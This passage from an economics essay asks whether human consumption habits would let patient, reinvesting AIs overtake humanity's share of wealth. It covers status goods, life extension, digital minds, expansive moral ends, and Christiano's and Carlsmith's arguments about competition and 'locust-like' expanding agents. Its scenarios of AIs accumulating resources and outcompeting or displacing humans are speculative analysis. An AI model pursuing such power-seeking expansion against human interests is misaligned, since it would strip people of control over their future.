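| Weight on relative consumption, δ | Effective curvature | Consumption rate | Years for relative wealth to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 15.5% | 4.5 |
| 1/3 | 1.67 | 12.6% | 5.5 |
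| 1/2 | 1.5 | 10.7% | 6.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 69 |

People in this model expect their neighbours to be far richer in ten years, so they save to keep up. They do this only if the curvature is above 1 and they have some foresight. Arrow and Dasgupta cite an estimate, based on American happiness surveys, that a rise in everyone's income improves a person's well-being two-thirds as much as the same rise in that person's income alone. That corresponds to a δ of a third, which lowers the consumption rate only from 15.5% to 12.6%.

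Harbaugh proposes the model to explain why saving rose sharply in countries such as Japan and South Korea after growth accelerated. People who expect to be richer would normally save less. In his example, however, saving can rise as growth speeds up if people also risk a large loss of income. But people may also have saved more simply because their spending habits hadn't caught up with their incomes.

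### Evidence that people care about rank

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half were willing to give up half their purchasing power to earn more than others. The proportion varies with the sums. In one set of published answers, 33% chose the lower income at these sums, and 48% did when every sum was four times as large. This suggests that getting richer doesn't make people care less about rank, though respondents were only imagining the higher incomes.

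In a survey of a random sample of Swedes by Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, reported in *Mea Culpa*, people cared a lot about having a higher income or a better car than others, but not about having more leisure or a safer car. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues, however, that answers to such surveys depend on how researchers design them and on what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show more interest in real income than in relative income.

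Luttmer found that Americans whose neighbours earn more report lower well-being, after allowing for their own income, but this doesn't necessarily lead them to spend more. Maurer and Meier found that peers had only a moderate effect on American households' consumption, after allowing for shocks that hit whole groups at once.

The Dutch Postcode Lottery provides a cleaner test because it picks winning postcodes at random. Arrow and Dasgupta cite a 2007 draft by Kapteyn and colleagues, who found essentially no effect on the consumption of winners' neighbours. However, the version published in 2011 found that non-entrants who lived next door to winners owned more cars than other non-entrants. Cars are among the most visible things people buy, so this fits the idea that people compete through display, but it doesn't show that rivalry drives most spending.

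Visible goods account for only 12% of average American spending, according to an estimate by Charles, Hurst and Roussanov cited in *Relative Concerns on Visible Consumption*. If people consumed 3% of their wealth a year and spent 12% of that on visible goods, they would spend 0.36% of their wealth on these goods each year, and only some of that would be for show. The share could be much higher among people who already had all the private comforts they wanted.

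People may also value exclusivity when nobody is watching. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) asked 118 people the most they would pay for a custom T-shirt. In some sessions, the experimenter first barred some participants at random from buying one. The median offer among those who could still buy was $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions where nobody was barred. The average offer rose by nearly 50%. In an online study of 100 people, the median offer for an art print rose from $4 to $6. Imas later wrote that willingness to pay roughly doubled in the experiments, but this fits only the T-shirt median.

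Another online experiment, with 446 people, tested the motive more directly. Participants were anonymous and stated what they would pay for a print if one, two or three others might be barred from buying it. When they knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, they offered 68 cents more with three people at risk than with one. When they knew that the others wanted it no more than they did, the number of people at risk had no significant effect on their offers. In the first group, 51% offered more as the number at risk rose, 29% didn't change their offer and 20% offered less.

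These experiments show that many people enjoy having what others want and can't get, and that a seller can create this value at almost no cost by turning buyers away. Each experiment involved only a few dollars, so we can't use them to estimate what fraction of a fortune people would spend on exclusivity.

### Who owns the scarce things

If people buy exclusive goods from one another, they keep most of the money as a group. Suppose they spend 2% of their wealth a year on limited editions, and a tenth of the price covers production. If human-owned companies sell the goods and their owners save the profits, people use up only 0.2% of their wealth. If AI-owned companies sell them instead, people lose the full 2%, and the AIs can reinvest nine-tenths of it. Human artists might have an advantage in this market if exclusivity adds more value to human-made work than to AI-made work, as it did in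 Imas and Mandel's experiment.

AI owners might want the same sites as people, if only to build on them. In Song's model, if everyone has the same relative taste for land and other things, the share of land an owner uses is a weighted average of their share of land ownership and their share of the other resources left after paying for machine-made goods. With k at 0.5, land ownership has a weight of one-third and other resources two-thirds. Suppose people own 90% of the land but have only 1% of the other resources. They would use about 31% of the land and rent out the rest of what they own. If they owned no land, they would use less than 1%.

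Land also gives people a way to share in growth without saving. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn about 5% of world income. Suppose people owned all of these resources, never sold any and spent all the rent, while AIs reinvested everything they earned from machines. People would keep 5% of world income as long as the resource share stayed at 5%, because the AIs' investment would raise rents. Trammell and Patel presume that the share would approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the world, though this could take a very long time. Owners who sold their land to AIs early on would miss most of that gain unless they reinvested the proceeds as patiently as the AIs did.

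Few people own land that would do this for them. Much of a typical house's value comes from the building or from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel note that the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. AIs could also expand into places nobody owns, such as outer space, which would keep rents on Earth down.

If AIs didn't want beaches, a fortune in beaches would also give its owner much less influence in a contest with patient AIs than its price suggests. People could bid up the price among themselves, but they couldn't trade the beaches to AIs for energy or computing power.

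Governments could take some sites off the market. Song considers a system in which people get non-tradable points, which they use to claim access to a public good in fixed supply. Even a very rich person couldn't outbid them without points. But people couldn't exchange their access for something they wanted more.

### Status from wealth, gifts and achievements

Veblen thought people used lavish consumption to advertise wealth that others couldn't see. If everyone could check a reliable list of fortunes, the wealthiest wouldn't need yachts to prove their wealth, and buying one would lower their rank. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who reaches the top and cares about their place in the future distribution of wealth to save almost everything.

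An owner with logarithmic utility and a 1% discount rate would normally consume 1% of their wealth a year. If they also get utility from how their wealth compares with the average, with a weight of s relative to consumption, their consumption rate falls to 1%/(1 + s). With equal weights, they consume 0.5% a year, and their wealth takes 139 years to halve relative to a patient AI's, instead of 69. This effect might not last if AIs held all the top places and people lost interest in the ranking, but people may go on comparing themselves mainly with one another.

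People might also compete by giving money away. That would keep the wealth in human hands if they endowed funds that reinvested most of their income, but not if they paid for lavish festivals.

Competing over achievements often takes more time than money. Hirsch described how people stay in education longer as more of them compete for the same leadership jobs. If people no longer worked for pay, they wouldn't lose wages by training for years, and someone who spent those years mastering chess would use very few resources. But achievements can be expensive when equipment affects who wins. Yacht owners could spend as wastefully on winning races as on having the largest yacht.

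## Life extension and digital experiences

People who have all the houses and yachts they want may still want more years to live, or experiences that no physical object could give them. Both wants might seem limitless, since few people tire of being alive and a computer could in principle generate any experience. Their effect in a contest with patient AIs depends on how much the years and experiences cost to provide, which could be far less than people would be willing to pay.

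### What another year of life is worth

Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, try to explain why Americans devote a growing share of their resources to health. In their simplest model, lifetime utility is life expectancy multiplied by the utility of a single year. People can raise their lifetime utility by consuming more each year, but each extra purchase adds less than the one before, while an extra year of life adds a whole year's utility however rich they are. As people get richer, they should therefore be willing to give up more consumption to live longer.

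Let c be a year's consumption, and count being dead as zero utility. The utility of a year alive is

**u = b + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),**

where γ is curvature and b is a constant that sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. If γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so b is also the most utility that a year can ever provide. In most questions about spending, adding a constant to utility changes nothing. Here it matters a great deal, because it determines how much someone would pay to be alive at all.

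An extra year of life adds u, and an extra unit of consumption adds c^(−γ). The year is therefore worth u ÷ c^(−γ) units of consumption. Dividing by c converts this into years of consumption:

**value of a year = b·c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1).**

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If today's consumption is 1 and curvature is 2, b must be 7, because 7 − 1 = 6. The table chooses b in the same way for each curvature. (At a curvature of 1, the value of a year is b + ln c.)

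| Consumption relative to today | Curvature of 1 | Curvature of 1.5 | Curvature of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 23 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 251 | 6,999 |

With a curvature of 2, someone who consumed $40 million a year, a thousand times as much as today's average American, would value a year of life at about $280 billion. They could never pay that much out of their consumption, but the formula applies to small gains, so they would pay about half a million dollars for an extra minute.

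Hall and Jones cite two studies suggesting that the value people put on their lives has grown about twice as fast as income. That fits a curvature of 2, though the studies cover much smaller increases in income than the bottom row of the table assumes.

### How much people would spend on health

Spending also depends on what the money achieves. In the simple model, the best division of a budget satisfies

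**health spending ÷ other consumption = θ × value of a year,**

where θ is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%. If θ is 0.03 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, health should take 15% of the budget. If other consumption grows tenfold, curvature is 2 and θ stays the same, health should take 67%. But if nobody could live past 100 whatever they spent, θ would fall towards zero as people approached that age, and health spending would stop rising.

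Hall and Jones used American data on deaths and spending by age to project that the best share of spending to devote to health would be 23% to 45% by 2050, and over 30% in most versions of the model. The actual share was 15% in 2000. *Life and Growth*, a later summary by Jones, reports that health spending rose from about 5% of American GDP in 1960 to more than 17%, and also rose in every other OECD country with data.

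Health can take a larger share of spending without raising the consumption rate. A household that eats out less to pay for better medicine, for example, may consume the same fraction of its wealth as before. Hall and Jones leave investment out of their totals, so a rising health share in their results doesn't imply a rising consumption rate.

The evidence on individuals fits the model less well. Within the United States, health spending rises less than proportionally with income. Hall and Jones suspect that insurance hides the effect of income by limiting patients' choices. Another explanation is that the rich can't buy much longer lives than the middle class can, because no treatment yet stops ageing.

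*The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) estimates the value of such a treatment using a model in which Americans choose how much to work and consume, given their health and chances of survival. A 40-year-old would pay $333,900 for slower ageing that added one year to life expectancy, but only $199,400 for an extra year without better health. For the whole country, including people not yet born, slower ageing would be worth about $38 trillion if it added one year and $367 trillion if it added ten. Spread over time, the ten-year gain is about a third of American GDP every year. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, finds that one extra year is worth about 4% to 5% of GDP annually across a range of countries.

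Each additional year of life is worth less to the same person. The 40-year-old would pay $189,600 for the thirtieth extra year, down from $333,900, partly because that year is so far away. In Hall and Jones, the value of life rises because consumption rises, so growing wealth could easily outweigh this decline.

### What life extension would cost

People would pay a great deal for antibiotics if they had to, but the price is low because antibiotics are cheap to make and many companies sell them.

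The American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR) has released a simulation tool that estimates how many American lives specific advances in ageing science would save and how much GDP growth they would produce. Even very large gains would not establish how much each patient would pay for the resulting treatment.

Slowing ageing could be worth far more to people than it costs. Felizzi (2026), in *Economic impact of biomarker-based aging interventions on healthcare costs and individual value*, models regular tests of how fast a person is ageing, combined with treatments or lifestyle changes that slow it down. In the most optimistic scenario, a person would be willing to pay 3.2 million Swiss francs for this. The tests would cost 1,200 francs a year, or 48,000 over forty years. An expensive drug would add to that cost, but it would have to cost about 3 million francs per person to close the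 gap.

An AI-owned company with the only cure for ageing could charge people a large part of their wealth and reinvest the profit. Competition or public ownership of the cure would bring the price down towards the cost of production, so who owns the research could affect people's share of wealth more than what the research costs.

People pay for research once, and everyone can use what it discovers. If developing a treatment for ageing cost $10 trillion, that would be a one-time loss of about 2% of what the world's households own today. If people waited until their wealth had grown tenfold, the loss would be 0.2%, but many people alive now would die before the treatment was developed.

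Further discoveries might keep getting harder. Hall and Jones estimate that saving one more 40-year-old's life through health spending cost $160,000 in 1950 and $1.9 million in 2000, after adjusting for inflation. The cost rose by 4.9% a year, about twice as fast as income. AI could reverse this trend. The interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes billions of AI researchers running on computers in orbit and sending drug designs back to Earth. Testing the drugs might still be slow, because researchers have to wait to see whether patients fall ill or die.

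**Upkeep.** Each person's treatments, replacement organs and monitoring would cost money every year. Suppose upkeep costs $100,000 a year for someone with $10 million. A fund to pay for it forever takes 10% of their wealth at a 10% return and 3.3% at a 30% return. If the cost rises by 5% a year, perhaps because older bodies need more repairs, those shares rise to 20% and 4%. AI could make upkeep cheaper if machines did the work. If patients insisted on human doctors and nurses, the cost could rise with wealth.

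**Safety.** Even people who didn't age would still die in accidents, and they might keep paying to make those rarer. This is how life extension could become truly bottomless. Suppose a 1% rise in spending on survival always cuts the remaining risk of death by θ%. Once deaths are rare, the best plan spreads this spending over time as if it were ordinary consumption with a curvature of 1 + θ. By the formula for a long-lived owner, spending on survival is then

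**(ρ + θr) ÷ (1 + θ)**

as a fraction of wealth. Hall and Jones's estimates of θ for death rates run from about 0.04 among the oldest Americans to 0.4 at some younger ages. With a 30% return and a 1% discount rate, these give 2.2% and 9.3% of wealth a year.

Both figures are lower than the 15.5% that someone with a curvature of 2 would consume without this option, because the prospect of buying more safety later gives people a reason to save, much as the prospect of new goods does. Other consumption would grow by 14.5% a year and safety spending by 21% to 28%, so safety would eventually take up most of the budget. People would still fall behind patient AIs, but more slowly.

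The cost of life extension seems more likely to be capped or grow slowly. Research is a shared cost, machines could do most of the upkeep, and a person can take only so many useful precautions without giving up the activities that make a long life enjoyable. This would not hold if money could always buy a little more safety.

### Patience and inheritance

A longer life also changes how people spend on everything else. Jones's model adds the risk of death to the discount rate, because people who may not be alive next year have less reason to put off spending. In one scenario, AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

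The effect is easiest to see for someone who knows when they will die and has no heirs. The table gives their consumption rate at a 30% return and a 1% discount rate.

| Years left to live | Curvature of 1 | Curvature of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 19.7% |
| 40 | 3.0% | 15.5% |
| 200 | 1.2% | 15.5% |

Living for another 200 years instead of 40 cuts the consumption rate by more than half at a curvature of 1. At a curvature of 2, the longer life makes almost no difference, because the high return already lets the owner consume a lot without running out.

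Longer lives would also mean fewer inheritances. Many heirs spend most of what they inherit within a decade, so more of the money might stay invested if the original owners lived on. But parents who expected to live for centuries might save less for their children, or give them money much earlier. Trammell told Patel that if people could live forever, those who never tire of accumulating capital might end up with most of the wealth even without many descendants. Immortality would therefore mainly help the most patient people keep their share of wealth.

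### The energy cost of digital experiences

Suppose people spent most of their time in virtual worlds, and each of 10 billion people had 100 kilowatts to run theirs. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If computers became as efficient as brains, 20 kilowatts could run a thousand characters, each with as much computing power as a human brain, leaving 80 kilowatts to simulate the surroundings.

All 10 billion people together would use 10^15 watts, a hundred times humanity's present energy use, which Shulman puts at around 10^13 watts. The sunlight reaching Earth carries about 2 × 10^17 watts, two hundred times what they would need. Shulman thinks people could harvest perhaps 5% to 10% of this sunlight, or 1 to 2 × 10^16 watts, before approaching the most energy that Earth can sustain. The virtual worlds would use 5% to 10% of that harvest. They would use about one part in 400 billion of the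 Sun's total output, which is roughly 4 × 10^26 watts.

At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, 100 kilowatts costs about $88,000 a year. That is 0.9% of a $10 million fortune and 0.009% of a $1 billion one. Chips would add to this cost, but better chips would produce the same experience with less energy.

The cost of digital experiences is effectively capped for people with ordinary bodies and senses, because they can look at only one scene at a time and, at some point, extra detail makes no difference to them. They could still pay for a world with billions of inhabitants that carried on in full detail when they weren't looking, but then they would want something other than experiences for themselves.

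### Faster minds

Running people's minds on computers would remove several of the limits on what one person can consume, so the cap could disappear. Nobody has shown that computers can do this, or that the result would be the same person.

A mind that ran a thousand times faster would live through a thousand years of experience in each calendar year. An owner who would have to spend $51,000 per waking hour at normal speed to keep consuming 3% of their wealth would need to spend only $51 per hour of experience. If 10 billion people sped up this much and each still used 100 kilojoules per second of experience (100 kilowatts at normal speed), they would need 10^18 watts. That is five times the sunlight reaching Earth but a negligible part of the Sun's output.

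The effect on patience could be worse than the energy bill. Someone with a curvature of 1 and a 1% discount rate takes 69 years to lose half their wealth relative to a patient AI. If they discounted by 1% for each year they experienced, and experienced a thousand years in each calendar year, they would lose half in 25 days. They would find an investment that paid 30% a year very unattractive, because they would experience a thousand years while waiting for the money.

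Digital people could also pause their minds. Someone who paused for ten years while their investments earned 30% a year would wake up almost 14 times richer, without having felt any delay. Whether digital life made people more or less patient would depend on how many chose to do this, and on whether they trusted others to look after their property in the meantime.

At any fixed speed, the cost of experience is still capped, though at a higher level. It would grow with wealth only if people kept buying more speed.

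### Larger minds

A person might also use extra computing power to feel or understand more at once. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that digital minds could become "super-beneficiaries", which turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than people can. Such minds might, for example, be cheaper to run or feel much more intense pleasure.

Getting more benefit from the same resources wouldn't by itself make digital minds spend more, because it would raise the value of consuming now and later by the same factor. A mind with a fixed limit on how much it can benefit might reach that limit with very few resources and then stop increasing its spending. Spending would keep up with wealth only if a larger mind could continue to benefit from more resources.

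In the interview, Trammell gives the example of someone who wants to turn their head into a "galaxy brain". If wellbeing grew in proportion to the size of the mind, this person's marginal utility would never fall. They would do best to invest first and enlarge their mind later, since at a 30% annual return, the resources needed for one unit of extra mind today would grow enough in ten years to provide almost 14. They might behave just like a patient AI for a long time.

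Once people with digital minds began to enlarge them, the cost would grow with their wealth. Using hardware they could otherwise rent out would cost them the lost rent, plus wear and power. At a 30% return, someone who devoted a tenth of their fortune to their own mind would consume at least 3% of their wealth a year. Physics might eventually limit the size of a single mind. In a tenth of a second, light travels about 30,000 kilometres, more than twice Earth's diameter, so a mind much wider than that couldn't react as a whole as quickly as a person does.

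### Many copies of one person

Copying avoids that limit, because each copy can be an ordinary-sized mind with its own life. Someone who cares only about their own experiences gains little when a copy enjoys a holiday elsewhere. But some people might regard their copies as themselves and value each copy's life as much as the original's.

The formula for the value of a year of life shows what they would do. Take a curvature of 2 and a b of 7, and let N copies share total consumption C equally. Total utility is

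**U = N × (7 − N/C).**

Total utility is highest when N = 3.5C. Each copy then consumes two-sevenths of what an average American does today, or about $11,400 a year, and total utility is 12.25C. Doubling the budget doubles both the number of copies and total utility, so marginal utility diminishes for each copy but not for the budget as a whole.

Like the owner of the galaxy brain, this person would want to invest for as long as possible before spending, but they might not manage to. Copies made early would have their own living expenses, and few could earn enough to cover them if machines did all the productive work. If people made copies faster than their wealth grew, each copy would also have less to live on.

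The table shows how much power 10 billion people would use if they both copied themselves and sped up their minds, again assuming that a mind running at ordinary speed uses 100 kilowatts.

| Copies of each person | Speed | Total power in watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary | 10^15 | 1 part in 400 billion |
| 1 | 1,000 times faster | 10^18 | 1 part in 400 million |
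| 1 million | ordinary | 10^21 | 1 part in 400,000 |
| 1 million | 1,000 times faster | 10^24 | 1 part in 400 |

Even the scenario in the bottom row would leave almost all of the Sun's output for other uses. But people who want more copies would have no particular reason to stop at a million. Running 400 billion copies of each person at ordinary speed would use all the Sun's power, and if the number of copies doubled every year, it would reach that level in less than 39 years.

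## Human ends that can absorb any amount of wealth

Some people have expansive ends, which are aims that can use any amount of resources without their marginal value falling much. Examples include making ever more copies of oneself, creating as many happy lives as possible, settling every star system within reach, and owning more for the sake of owning more. Most expansive ends are much cheaper to pursue later, so people who have them would usually do best to save nearly everything while the economy is growing fast. They would therefore not necessarily use up their wealth and fall behind patient AIs, even though nothing would ever satisfy them.

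### Ends that run out and ends that don't

Creating happy lives is the standard example. Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, so they value the trillionth happy life as much as the first. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how many such lives there could be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has around 10^13 stars. If each supported 10 billion people, 10^23 people could be alive at once, more than ten trillion times as many as today. If people lived as computer simulations, those stars could power about 10^38 of them.

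An end can be expansive without being purely utilitarian. Someone might also value diversity, which gets harder to add to as the population grows, but their end would still be expansive if a significant part of what they cared about simply added up across lives.

Other moral aims can be fully met with a limited amount of wealth. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call these values "resource-satiable". One of their examples is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone alive. At the time, this would have cost about $300 trillion a year, nearly four times world output. If households became a thousand times richer than they are now, it would cost about 0.06% of their wealth a year, and even people who cared only slightly about poverty might pay for it. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "epsilon-magnanimity" for generosity that satisfies a wide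 range of values with a tiny fraction of total resources.

Growth doesn't make it easier to satisfy ends that can absorb any amount of wealth. A total utilitarian with a thousand times as much wealth could create a thousand times as many lives, and would still value one more life as much as the one before it.

Influence over other people's beliefs can absorb wealth for a different reason. In Patel's interview, Trammell describes an arms race over politics, philosophy or religion. If two churches both double what they spend on missionaries, neither may gain a single convert, but a church that stopped spending could lose converts to the other. Utilitarian philanthropy isn't an arms race, because the happy lives one donor creates don't cancel those another creates. Whether monuments are an arms race depends on the goal. Someone who wants the tallest statue has rivals from the start, but someone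 who wants a statue of themselves in every star system has none until they run out of star systems.

### How a linear aim limits ordinary spending

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) works through an example in which people have both kinds of ends. Each person's utility is

**U = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,**

where x is what they spend on basics and luxuries for themselves, y is what they spend on a private aim such as simulations of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on a shared aim, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people.

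An extra dollar of x adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x reaches $400. Beyond that, a dollar always adds more if it goes to the private aim. Someone who owned all $100 trillion of wealth in the example would spend $400 on ordinary goods and the rest on simulations, even though they would always enjoy a little more luxury.

Being able to invest lowers the ceiling on the owner's personal spending further. At a 30% return, a dollar grows into a hundred in less than eighteen years. If the owner could wait that long, each dollar they spent on themselves today would mean giving up 2.5 units of utility instead of 0.025, so they would cut that spending to four cents.

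Nobody lives like this, and Forethought is very unsure what people's preferences will be in the long run. It points out that people's behaviour today also fits a model in which they devote a fixed fraction of their resources to each kind of good. Someone who always gave a tenth of their spending to an expansive end and kept the rest for themselves might use up their wealth about as fast as anybody else. An expansive end makes a large difference only if people are willing to move money towards it as their ordinary wants matter less.

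People may also have to cooperate to fund a shared aim. If 10 billion people share the $100 trillion equally and act separately, they spend $4 trillion on ordinary goods, $96 trillion on private simulations and nothing on the shared aim. If they can make a binding agreement to act together, they spend $1 trillion on ordinary goods and $99 trillion on the shared aim, because each dollar a person gives is then matched by everyone else, for a total of $10 billion. Forethought finds it surprisingly hard to design voluntary contracts that would stop people from relying on others to give. Governments have usually funded public goods through taxes.

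### The case for investing first

Like the person who wants a galaxy brain, an owner who has a linear aim, does not discount the future and earns a positive return does best to spend nothing on that aim until growth ends. If creating one happy simulated life costs $1 million, investing that sum for fifty years would pay for about 500,000 lives at a 30% annual return, or 117 at 10%. If the cost of a simulated life also fell by 20% a year, the number of lives the money could buy would grow by 62.5% a year at a 30% return.

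In the formula for a long-lived owner, a linear aim has a curvature of zero, so the owner has no reason to spread spending over time. They save everything if the return is above their discount rate and spend everything at once if it is below. During a boom, an owner who didn't discount the future would differ from a patient AI only in having to pay for their own food and housing.

Bostrom calculates that every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses the potential for about 10^29 simulated lives, because the energy of its stars goes unused. But a star like the Sun lasts about ten billion years, so a year's delay wastes only about a ten-billionth of its energy. An owner whose resources are growing by 30% a year gains vastly more by reinvesting first. The waste becomes a good reason to start spending only when growth has almost stopped.

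Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Someone with this aim might spend heavily now on preventing catastrophes and nothing on creating lives. If those catastrophes would also have destroyed the patient AIs, the AIs would benefit from the spending without paying for it.

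Investing first stops making sense if the owner is likely to lose the money. Suppose war or government seizure could wipe out everything in any given year. At a 30% return, waiting another year increases the expected amount only if the chance of that loss is below 23%. At a 10% return, the chance must be below 9%. The owner should also count the chance that their heirs, or the people who run their foundation, will want something else.

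Because the aim is linear, going over the limit has an abrupt effect. At a 10% return, an owner who sees an 8% yearly risk saves everything. One who sees a 10% risk, and expects it to last, spends everything immediately. People with expansive ends could therefore be humanity's best savers in one decade and its worst in the next. (A patient AI with the same fears would also spend its wealth.)

Even people who are impatient to see results would have reason to save first. Suppose someone with forty years to live wants a city on Mars to exist before they die. They would do best to wait until near the end, when a 30% annual return would have multiplied their money about 36,000 times. If they want to watch the city grow for thirty years, they would still save for the first ten, though they would then have only about 14 times their original money.

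People whose aims are tied to the present need to spend sooner. Bostrom considers utilitarians who care only about people who already exist or will exist regardless of what we do. These utilitarians should give speed more weight than others do, because people alive today can benefit from advanced technology only if it reaches them before they die. Groups in an arms race to spread their beliefs may also gain by spending early, if the winner gets to teach the next generation.

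### Telling consumption from reinvestment

For someone who wants to settle space, a rocket is both part of the goal and a means to further settlement, so it is hard to say whether buying one is consumption. One test is whether the purchase yields resources that the owner or other people can later use for something else.

| Use of wealth | Reinvestment if | Consumption if |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket | it carries equipment that produces more than the trip cost | it takes tourists around the Moon |
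| Settlement | it produces a surplus that people can use elsewhere | it needs supplies from Earth indefinitely |
| Child | the child inherits wealth and keeps it invested | the money pays for food, care and upbringing |
| Simulated city | the inhabitants produce more than they use | the city only uses up power and computing time |
| Self-copying probe | it and its copies follow later instructions | nobody can change what they do |

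Whether people have lost control of wealth can depend on whether we mean one person or humanity as a whole. Someone who pays for a settlement many light-years away may lose control of that money if the settlement stops taking orders from them. If the settlers are people, the money is still under human control, as an inheritance is after it passes from parent to child.

Whether the simulated city ties up its computers permanently also depends on what the owner is willing to do. The owner could in principle switch them to other work tomorrow. But if the city has conscious inhabitants, turning it off might amount to killing them, and an owner who refuses to do that has committed the computers permanently. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone creating a digital mind could be required to set aside enough money to support it first. If that fund earned 10% a year and the new mind spent all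 of the income, the fund would last forever but never grow. Relative to the wealth of a patient AI that reinvested all its income at the same rate, the fund would halve about every seven years.

Official statisticians don't apply this test. Trammell notes that GDP includes only final consumption goods and investment goods. Patel asked how statisticians would count a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that travels to another star system and builds copies of itself there. Trammell imagined treating the probe as a person that owns itself and chooses between paying for a baby probe and paying for a ballerina, which it doesn't value very much. Imas replied that with AI beings, everything depends on how we do the accounting. Each copy would presumably be an investment if statisticians treated the probe as a machine, but more like a child if they treated it as a person.

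Trammell also thinks that labour's share of income, "the way we usually count it", could be high in a world of such probes. Probes that build each other without buying or selling anything might never appear in the figures. People could then seem to earn most of the income and consume most of the output while probes occupied most of the galaxy.

### Why the long-term part of people's preferences matters most

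Christiano answered the worry about consumption by counting only people's long-term preferences. He gives a fuller reason for this in *Why might the future be good?* (2013).

Christiano argues that once agents can plan far ahead, competition favours patience rather than the selfishness many people expect. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves should both start by gathering resources and defending them. Patient investors end up with more money, and people who care about what government looks like in a century will use their political influence for that instead of for winning today. The people with the most influence in a thousand years will therefore be those who care today about what happens then.

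Christiano offers two explanations for why history doesn't look much like this. Animals, and to a large extent people and organisations, don't work backwards from distant goals. They also can't reliably pass on their values. A foundation, for example, has to hire new staff, and over time its aims drift towards those of the people it can hire. Machines that plan well and keep the same aims could remove both obstacles.

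In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether people would build such machines in time, and whether the machines would be efficient enough to survive competition from other designs. Christiano put the probability that people would manage this at more than 50% but less than 90%. Selection for patience also doesn't ensure that those selected will want anything good. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) criticises Christiano's optimism and notes that if we shouldn't expect a good future, preventing astronomical suffering becomes more important relative to ensuring humanity's survival.

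### Carlsmith's locusts

Patience may not be enough to keep up with rivals that want only to expand and use up resources as fast as possible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this worry in "Can goodness compete?", a talk from July 2025, and calls such values "locust-like". A utilitarian and an AI that wants paperclips can follow the same strategy until the end, when they use their resources to make happy lives or paperclips. But a locust-like rival might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Neither of the others would want to copy that, because they would have nothing left to use.

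At close to the speed of light, a 1% advantage in speed gives a lead of about 10 million years over a distance of a billion light-years. The faster side could claim nearly everything ahead of the slower one. The consumption gap doesn't measure the slower side's disadvantage, since both sides might be putting everything they have into expansion.

The two sides also can't negotiate a way out, because the locust wants to burn galaxies. The utilitarian and the paperclip-maker, by contrast, would both gain from an agreement not to burn them. Carlsmith also expects milder versions of the problem. An agent that starts to value power or growth for its own sake may gain a slight advantage over one that values them only as means, so competition could gradually push values in that direction. People who accumulate wealth for its own sake have already partly shifted in this way.

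The size of this loss depends on the physics of space travel and war. If probes travel at close to the speed of light, burning more fuel gains very little. A probe that will eventually create happy lives also needs only a few more instructions than one that won't. And if a star system is easier to defend than to conquer, slower settlers can keep what they have. A commenter on the talk put the chance that defense is easier at about 80%, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of how confident people are about space warfare. He also admits that picking whichever rival values would cause the most trouble is a bit of a cheat.

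The obvious remedy is to stop anyone from creating such agents or letting them grow powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require something like this, but he fears the control it would take, which could lead to tyranny or to a world that never learns or changes.

### When the spending finally happens

Growth has to slow eventually. Once settlers use everything near them, their resources can grow no faster than a sphere that expands at the speed of light. That limit is 3% a year after a century and 0.3% a year after a thousand years. By then, most of their stars are too far behind the frontier to help it move faster, so they can use those stars to support happy lives without giving up any new territory.

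By the loss formula, someone who invests for a thousand years and then spends everything on creating lives has lost 100% of their wealth relative to an owner who never spends, even though creating lives was what they were saving for. A patient AI that wanted paperclips would also have to spend its wealth on making them at some point. If people held 90% of the reachable stars when expansion ended, those stars could go towards human ends, and it wouldn't matter much who had more wealth left afterwards, unless people had spent so much that they could no longer defend what they had built.

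Spending wealth early reduces how much people can ever do, and how bad that is depends on what they want. Someone whose wants can all be met with limited resources could see their share of a vastly richer world fall from 90% to 1% and still have everything they want, provided the 1% was secure. Someone with an end that can absorb any amount of wealth would lose almost everything they cared about, but they would also have had a strong reason to save. People would have the most to regret if they discovered such an end only after long reflection, when they had already spent most of their wealth on other things.

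## How differences between people change the total

Total human consumption divided by total human wealth determines humanity's share of the world's wealth. This ratio can differ from a typical person's consumption rate because it weights people by their wealth, so someone with $1 billion counts as much as a hundred thousand people with $10,000 each. Over long periods, even today's weighted average is misleading, because people who consume a smaller share of their wealth come to own more of the total, which gives their habits more weight.

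### A frugal tenth

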